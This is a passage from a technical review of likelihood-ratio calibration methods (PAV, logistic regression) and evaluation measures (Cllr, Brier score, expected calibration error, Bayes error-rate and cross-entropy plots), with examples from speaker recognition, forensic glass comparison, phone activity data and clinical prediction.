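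Morrison argues that when two methods have the same Cllr, the better one is the one whose LLRs look more like those of a calibrated Gaussian system. This is a weak criterion, because LLRs can be perfectly calibrated without being Gaussian, and Morrison acknowledges that another family of distributions could have served as the goal. A more direct test would compare the actual curves at the thresholds users need. The glass data show the danger of relying on shape. The new method produced a likelihood ratio of about 10^15 from only 320 sources, while a published method for limiting extreme values had capped the ratios for the same data at about 34,000.

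The amount of data probably explains why PAV did well in 2013, and over most of the plot in 2014, but badly in Morrison's simulations. Theory also suggests that PAV needs a lot of data. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the average gap between PAV's probabilities and the true frequencies shrinks at least about as fast as the sixth root of the number of training cases grows. At the slowest rate the proof allows, halving the gap would take more than 64 times as much data. The gap may shrink faster on real data, but the proof covers only the average gap, so it gives no guarantee for the rare high scores that matter at strict thresholds.

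Smoothing PAV's steps may help at extreme thresholds. In *Calibration in Context* (2026), a case study of multiclass classifiers, a smoothed version of PAV improved calibration without reducing discrimination. The study did not cover likelihood ratios at extreme thresholds, so its result is only a reason to try smoothing there.

### Recent practice

Logistic regression is still widely used. *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems* (Bousquet and Rouvier, 2026) describes it as one of the most common ways to combine the scores of several recognisers. The toolkit *WeDefense* uses it for fake-audio detectors. The developers had already converted the network's probabilities to LLRs by removing the class proportions of the training data, so the raw outputs should in principle have been calibrated. But on the evaluation set, one detector had a Cllr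 of 5.9, far worse than the 1 of a system that ignores its input. Logistic regression reduced the detector's Cllr to 0.91.

Comparisons of calibrators at more than one threshold can mislead if the developer chooses a new threshold after each calibration. *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives results for a detector on a software-security benchmark. The table compares no calibration, Platt scaling (a form of logistic regression) and PAV:

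| Calibration | False alarms and misses at a fixed threshold of 0.5 | False alarms and misses at a retuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 and 10 | 11 and 14 |
| Platt scaling | 14 and 11 | 11 and 14 |
| PAV | 24 and 1 | 11 and 14 |

In the second column, where the researchers chose each threshold on validation data to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, the three methods give identical error counts. This is expected because an order-preserving calibration moves the best threshold but leaves the ranking almost intact. The choice of calibrator matters only when the application sets the threshold, as in the first column. Even there, the totals are 24, 25 and 25 errors, so the results for this detector are little evidence for or against any of the methods.

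Calibration can also affect the ranking when a system combines several LLRs. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) describes verifiers that must reject both other speakers and fake speech. The combined LLR depends on a weighted sum of two inverse likelihood ratios, one from a speaker recogniser and one from a fake-speech detector. If either ratio has the wrong scale, it dominates the sum in trials where it should not, which changes the order of the combined scores. The developers therefore fitted both calibrations together by logistic regression, weighting the three classes of trial by their effective priors, even though the challenge used a minimum cost, which calibration does not normally affect.

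The choice of training trials can matter as much as the choice of function. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) uses logistic regression to assess whether one person wrote two texts. Analysts have to decide which texts to pair as examples of different authors, and this choice can systematically change the LLRs. A weight or a more flexible curve cannot correct for training pairs that do not resemble the case.

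A single function also treats every trial alike, and Wei and colleagues object that it cannot adjust to a trial's language or duration. Bousquet and Rouvier measured a related problem by sorting trials by how reliably a neural recogniser could represent the recordings. The equal error rate was 6.35% in the least reliable tenth and 1.27% in the most reliable. The distribution of target scores changed with reliability, while that of non-target scores barely did. The same score must therefore correspond to different likelihood ratios in different groups, so a single function can be right only on average.

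Their remedy was to average the usual logistic regression with another whose coefficients depend on reliability. On about 7.4 million trials, this lowered both the equal error rate and Cllr for all but one of the recogniser combinations they tested. They do not report error rates at individual operating points, so the improvement could be mostly at moderate thresholds, where errors are plentiful, and much smaller at a threshold of 6.9.

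## Single-number summaries and other plots

Most of the comparisons between calibration methods relied on Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, because numbers are easier to rank than curves. Cllr combines the same error rates shown in the normalised Bayes error-rate plot into one number, but it gives very little weight to extreme operating points, so a system can have a good Cllr and still perform poorly at the thresholds its users need.

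### Cllr as the area under a curve

Brümmer and de Villiers define Cllr as a scale factor times the area under the curve of the unnormalised error rate against x, the log odds of the effective prior p. They do not specify the scale factor. The area is easiest to calculate one trial at a time.

Suppose a target trial has an LLR of L. The system misses it whenever L is below the Bayes threshold −x, which means at every x below −L. A miss has a weight of p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so the trial adds this much to the area:

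∫ from −∞ to −L of 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) dx = log(1 + exp(−L))

A non-target trial causes a false alarm at every x from −L upwards, with a weight of 1 − p, and adds log(1 + exp(L)). Averaging over the T targets and N non-targets gives:

area = (1 / T) × sum over targets of log(1 + exp(−LLR)) + (1 / N) × sum over non-targets of log(1 + exp(LLR))

The default system gives every trial an LLR of zero, so each term is log 2 and the area is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Dividing by that number gives the default system a score of exactly 1:

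Cllr = area / (2 log 2)

This also makes Cllr a weighted average of y, the height of the normalised curve. The weight at each operating point is min(p, 1 − p) / (2 log 2), and the weights add up to 1. Half of the weight lies between effective priors of 29% and 71%, and 90% lies between 6.7% and 93.3%. The part of the plot to the left of x = −4.6 has 0.7% of the weight, and the part to the left of −6.9 has 0.07%. Dividing by the default error rate magnifies these regions, so a fault that dominates the left half of the plot may hardly change Cllr.

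Two systems can have the same Cllr but very different error rates at some operating points. The Gaussian system with σ = 3 has a Cllr of 0.24 when calibrated, and either doubling or halving every LLR raises it to 0.31. Yet at x = −6.9 the doubled LLRs lead to more than four times as many errors as the prior alone, while the halved LLRs lead to no more errors than the prior alone. The operating points to the left of −6.9 together contribute only about 0.006 to the doubled system's Cllr. Ferrer and Ramos found a similar tie in a simulation, where multiplying a calibrated classifier's log probabilities by 2 or by 0.48 gave the same cross-entropy.

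Gross errors do show up in Cllr, because it has no upper limit. If one of 1,000 target trials receives an LLR of −1,000, that trial alone adds 0.72 to Cllr.

### Other ways to weight the thresholds

Every proper scoring rule for two classes is a weighted average over decision thresholds, and Cllr comes from one particular choice of weights. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, give a compact form of this result. Let q be the stated probability of a target and t a threshold on that probability. A target with q below t costs 1 − t, a non-target with q above t costs t, and a correct decision costs nothing. The penalty under any proper scoring rule is then

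∫ from 0 to 1 of w(t) × (cost at threshold t) dt

where the weight w(t) is never negative. For a target, only the thresholds above q contribute. The two best-known rules follow from simple weights:

| Rule | Weight w(t) | Penalty for a target | Penalty for a non-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 / (t × (1 − t)) | −log q | −log(1 − q) |
| Brier | 2 | (1 − q)² | q² |

If all the weight is on one threshold, the rule becomes the cost of a single accept-or-reject application. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* points out that NIST's 2012 cost belongs to the same family and puts almost equal weights on two thresholds.

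The logarithmic rule weights all thresholds equally on a log-odds scale, which is why Cllr is an area over x. With equal priors, the average Brier score is instead the area under the unnormalised error-rate curve when the horizontal axis shows p. The default system's curve is then a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 1/2, so its score is 1/4. About two millionths of that area lies to the left of p = 0.001, compared with 0.07% for Cllr, so the Brier score is even less sensitive to faults at strict thresholds.

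Other papers may list different weights for the same rules. Ferrer and Ramos, for example, raise the costs above by dividing them by t × (1 − t). They therefore give the logarithmic rule a uniform weight over t, which leaves the product of weight and cost the same.

Ferrer and Ramos recommend the logarithmic rule when an application has no specific needs, and they warn against the Brier score in high-stakes work because it barely penalises bad probabilities near 0 and 1. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, reject both rules. They call the logarithmic weights "pathological" because they grow without limit towards thresholds where one type of error costs almost nothing, and they use the same word for the Brier weights, which treat every cost ratio as equally likely.

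The logarithmic rule gives more weight to extreme thresholds, but Cllr is still insensitive to them because the default system's Bayes error-rate shrinks as fast as the weight grows. Only a system that does far worse than the default there can accumulate a large penalty. No fixed set of weights suits both an archive investigator with a prior of one in a thousand and a clinic that never works with priors below 10%. Cllr gives too little weight to the thresholds that matter to the investigator, while for the clinic a few absurd LLRs can spoil a score that otherwise describes its needs well.

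Plaud and colleagues applied the threshold form to commercial language models that don't expose their probabilities but let a user shift the balance between two possible answers. One such query shows whether the hidden probability is above a chosen threshold. An evaluator who draws a random threshold for each test question and weights the resulting loss gets an unbiased estimate of the Brier score or the logarithmic penalty. The random thresholds add sampling noise. For the Brier score, with uniformly drawn thresholds, the added variance is at most 1/(3n) for n questions. For the logarithmic penalty, it is unbounded if the model makes very confident errors.

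### Calibration loss

To separate calibration from discrimination, an evaluator can compute Cllr again after PAV has recalibrated the LLRs with the true labels. The calibration loss is the difference:

calibration loss = Cllr − Cllr after PAV

Since PAV reaches the minimum error rate at every operating point, the calibration loss is also the area between the unnormalised actual and minimum curves, divided by 2 log 2. In the ten-trial example, PAV reduces Cllr from 1.28 to 0.61, so the calibration loss is about 0.66. Two trials, the target at −2.5 and the non-target at 4, account for 0.95 of the 1.28.

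Ferrer and Ramos trace this measure to a 2006 paper by Brümmer and du Preez and propose a more general version, in which the evaluator may use any recalibration method, preferably trained on data other than the test set. Training on separate data removes the unfair advantage that PAV gets from seeing the test labels. The general version also works for more than two classes, but a poor recalibration method makes the loss look small.

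McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, used Cllr to screen 171 systems, one for each pair of 19 activities such as walking, punching and riding a tram. Volunteers carried four iPhones at once while performing the activities. A classifier scored each minute of the phones' stored movement records, and logistic regression converted the scores to likelihood ratios. McCarthy and colleagues call a system useful if its Cllr is below 1, and 167 of the 171 systems met that criterion.

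That label is a little generous, because a Cllr below 1 means only that a system beats the default on average over all operating points. It may still do worse at some of them. McCarthy and colleagues reduced this risk by capping extreme likelihood ratios, so that at thresholds above the cap the system rejects every trial, as the default does. They thought it impractical to draw a full set of plots for every pair, so they drew them only for the best and the worst. Cllr works well as a first filter, but they advise a fuller analysis before anyone uses a system in a case.

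The worst pair was train against tram, with a Cllr of 1.02 that fell to 0.94 after PAV, a calibration loss of 0.08. McCarthy and colleagues describe the calibration as close to optimal and attribute the result to poor discrimination. Most of the Cllr does come from discrimination, but a perfectly calibrated system cannot have a Cllr above 1, so the calibration loss makes this one worse than ignoring the phone. Even without that loss, it would be only 6% better than ignoring the phone.

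Their comparison of classifiers also shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for Cllr. A random forest classified 86.6% of the samples correctly, and CatBoost, the method they chose, classified 85.0% correctly. But after the same type of calibration, CatBoost had the better (lower) mean Cllr, 0.504 compared with 0.609 for the random forest.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which applies to posterior probabilities. An evaluator with LLRs must first combine them with a prior. The evaluator then sorts the trials into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of targets there:

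expected calibration error = sum over bins of (trials in bin / all trials) × |share of targets − average stated probability|

Equal-width bins are badly suited to strict thresholds. With equal priors, every LLR above 2.2 corresponds to a probability above 0.9 and falls into the last of ten bins, including NIST's thresholds of 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. Suppose a tenth of all trials should have an LLR of 4.6 but receive 9.2. The system overstates their likelihood ratios about a hundredfold, but the probability rises only from 0.990 to 0.9999, which adds about 0.001 to the expected calibration error.

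Errors within a bin can also cancel, as Plaud and colleagues note. Suppose half of the trials in a bin have a stated probability of 0.81 and turn out to be targets 89% of the time, while the other half have a stated probability of 0.89 and are targets 81% of the time. The average stated probability and the overall proportion of targets are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the total, although every probability in it is wrong and the two halves are ranked in the wrong order.

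Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer trials in each, so chance differences can look like miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos point out that binning is itself a recalibration method and that, in the papers they surveyed, evaluators always fitted it to the test data. The measure is too high if the bins overfit, and too low if binning describes the miscalibration poorly. For more than two classes, the usual version checks only the probability of the class the system chose.

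Schneider and colleagues raise a deeper objection by proving that no weighting of accept-or-reject applications produces the expected calibration error. The cost of such decisions is a sum over trials, so changing one trial's output changes the cost by an amount that does not depend on the other outputs. The expected calibration error is a binned average, so the same change can raise or lower it depending on which other trials share the bin. Expected calibration error and decision cost can therefore rank two systems in opposite orders, whatever thresholds the users have.

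### Should evaluators report calibration separately?

Ferrer and Ramos object to choosing systems by calibration, even with their own measure, calibration loss, which they want developers to use only for diagnosis. Many papers report accuracy alongside a calibration measure, but those two numbers don't determine which system is better when one has better calibration and the other has better accuracy. A proper scoring rule does, because it measures the overall quality of the output. Developers can then use the calibration loss to see how much of the total loss recalibration could remove.

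They quote several papers that take the opposite view, including one that calls calibration "essential for the safe application of neural networks". The best argument for that view is that a calibrated system never does worse than the default at any threshold, so a supplier can offer it to users whose priors and costs are unknown. A low Cllr doesn't guarantee this, as the doubled Gaussian system shows. But calibration loss and expected calibration error are averages too, so a system can have a small value of either and still do serious harm at one threshold. The argument therefore supports publishing the whole curve more than it supports adding another summary number.

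Reporting discrimination and calibration separately can also show how to fix a system that serves some people worse than others. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, examined predictions of death in hospital for African American and white patients in a public set of intensive-care records. The area under the ROC curve, which ignores calibration, was noticeably better for African American patients, but accuracy averaged over a range of death rates was lower for them. The predictions were good at separating African American patients who died from those who survived, but they were badly miscalibrated. For white patients, miscalibration reduced accuracy by almost nothing. A hospital could therefore recalibrate the predictions for African American patients instead of replacing the model.

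Flores and colleagues caution that the dataset is too small to generalise from, since African American patients and patients who died each made up about a tenth of it. The method is still a good model for reporting because it expresses calibration and discrimination in the same units as the overall score, so readers can see which matters more.

### Related plots

The normalised Bayes error-rate plot is one of several graphs that researchers use to examine likelihood ratios or probabilities:

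| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised Bayes error-rate plot | Log odds of the effective prior | Error rate divided by the default system's | Checking decisions over a wide range of thresholds |
| Applied-probability-of-error curve | Log odds of the effective prior | Error rate | Showing the area that Cllr measures |
| Empirical cross-entropy plot | Log prior odds | Average logarithmic penalty at that prior | Showing the value of forensic evidence at each prior |
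| Tippett plot | LLR | Share of each class above that LLR | Showing how often and how strongly evidence misleads |
| Reliability diagram | Stated probability | Observed share of targets | Showing the direction of a calibration fault |
| Cost curve | Effective prior | Error rate, or a rescaled expected cost | Comparing classifiers when priors and costs vary |
| Decision curve | Threshold on the stated probability | Net benefit | Judging whether a medical prediction is worth using |

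The applied-probability-of-error curve is Brümmer's older graph. It suits a reader interested in Cllr, because areas on it have a direct meaning.

A Tippett plot contains everything needed to calculate y. At the Bayes threshold, the non-target curve gives the false-alarm rate and the target curve gives 1 minus the miss rate. But it is hard to judge calibration from the plot by eye. At a threshold of 6.9, false-alarm rates of 0.01% and 0.1% look identical on an ordinary scale, but the first adds 0.1 to y and the second adds 1.0.

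Reliability diagrams usually plot the same bins as the expected calibration error, and a calibrated system follows the diagonal. Forensic scientists often draw a version without bins, with the system's LLR on the horizontal axis and the LLR after PAV on the vertical axis. Both versions show whether outputs are too high or too low in each part of their range. They do not show how many decisions the miscalibration would change or how serious those changes would be.

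Flores and colleagues trace graphs of value against decision threshold to Thompson and Brier, and note that machine-learning researchers later rediscovered them more than once. The medical form, the decision curve, keeps the prior fixed at the frequency of the disease and varies the threshold t at which a doctor would treat. Its usual vertical axis is

net benefit = π × (1 − Pmiss) − (1 − π) × Pfa × t / (1 − t)

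When treating nobody is the better default, the last factor and the prior odds combine into exp(−x), and the formula becomes

net benefit = π × (1 − y)

A prediction therefore has a positive net benefit exactly when its normalised error rate is below 1. When treating everybody is the better default, the gain over that policy is again a positive number times 1 − y, so the two plots always lead to the same conclusion about whether a system is worth using. Decision curves express the gain in units of correctly treated patients, which doctors may find easier to interpret, but all the values are small when a disease is rare.

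### Empirical cross-entropy and the glass study

Forensic scientists rarely know the prior, which is for the court to decide, so they like to show performance at many priors with an empirical cross-entropy plot. The height of the plot is the penalty that prior-weighted logistic regression minimises, in base-2 logarithms, with the weight equal to the prior on the horizontal axis. At even prior odds it equals Cllr. The plot normally has three curves: the system, the system after PAV, and a reference that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 and peaks at a height of 1 at even odds. Many papers abbreviate empirical cross-entropy to ECE, which is also the usual abbreviation for the unrelated expected calibration error.

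*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* shows why a single number at even odds is not enough. Its data were chemical measurements of 1,053 glass panels from casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The system compared two sets of measurements and output a likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that both came from the same panel. The experiment used 21 random divisions of the panels into training, validation and test sets of 351 each, because the results depended heavily on which panels were in the test set.

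The run with median performance on the validation data had a Cllr of 0.0225 on its test data. An established system at the institute, which recalibrates its output in a separate step, averaged 0.022 on the same data. The best earlier system of the same type had reached only 0.15 on similar glass. The run's calibration loss was 0.007, or about 30% of its Cllr, compared with about 70% for the earlier system.

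The failure at very low prior odds, however, began at log prior odds of −3, where the median run did worse than always reporting a ratio of 1. The paper's LLRs use base-10 logarithms, so −3 presumably means odds of 1 to 1000, or x = −6.9. Such odds are realistic when a suspect is one of many people who could have left the glass. A few pairs of different panels caused the failure, because their exaggerated LLRs strongly supported a match.

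Cllr could hardly have revealed this fault. If a system merely matched the default everywhere to the left of −6.9, its Cllr would rise by about 0.0007, a small part of 0.0225. The usual measure of calibration loss would be unlikely to reveal it either, because forensic scientists calculate it at even odds. The evidence for the fault is limited, since a few pairs of panels can determine the result at such low odds. A court would still have reason to distrust very large ratios from this system until more data were available.

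The cross-entropy and error-rate plots might not show the fault at the same point. Each point on a cross-entropy plot averages over many thresholds, as prior-weighted logistic regression does, while the error-rate plot at x = −6.9 uses only the threshold of 6.9. But if a system's average cost is higher than the default's, its cost must be higher for at least one threshold. The normalised Bayes error-rate curve for the median run must therefore rise above 1 somewhere, and it would show which users the fault affects.

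### Averaging over a chosen range

An evaluator who needs a single number can average over only the operating points that matter. Flores and colleagues propose this for medicine, where the logarithmic score covers a range of priors too wide to be clinically useful. They ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible frequency of a disease and average the benefit between those limits, with equal weight across the log odds. If the limits are one case in 10,000 and one in 100, about half of the weight falls on frequencies above one in 1,000.

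For LLRs with equal error costs, the calculation needs only a small change to Cllr. Let the range run from x1 to x2, and let c be −LLR, moved to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. The area under the error-rate curve within the range is then the sum of two averages:

- over targets, log(1 + exp(c)) − log(1 + exp(x1))
- over non-targets, log(1 + exp(−c)) − log(1 + exp(−x2))

Dividing by the default system's area over the same range again gives the default a score of 1. For the Gaussian system and a range from x = −6.9 to −4.6, the results are:

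| LLRs | Cllr | Cost within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Doubled | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| Halved | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The bounded cost distinguishes between the doubled and halved versions, which Cllr could not. It also shows that even the calibrated system removes only 28% of the default's cost in this range, which is not apparent from a Cllr of 0.24. However, it does not detect faults outside the range, so two laboratories can compare results only if they choose the same limits.

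Schneider and colleagues go further and let the evaluator choose any distribution over the costs. In their experiments, the resulting scores ranked models consistently with the benefit those models later brought, while the conventional measures did not. This result is partly expected, because a score that averages benefits under the right distribution must rank models by average benefit. In practice, the distribution is hard to choose, and an evaluator who chooses badly will get a precise score for the wrong distribution of costs.

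All these averages also assume that the user decides each trial separately by comparing its LLR with a threshold. An investigator who will check the 100 highest-scoring recordings, whatever their LLRs, does not use a fixed threshold. Schneider and colleagues prove that neither the logarithmic nor the Brier score ranks systems correctly for selecting a fixed number of cases. Only the order of the scores matters to that investigator, so counting the targets among the top 100 is a better test than any measure of calibration.
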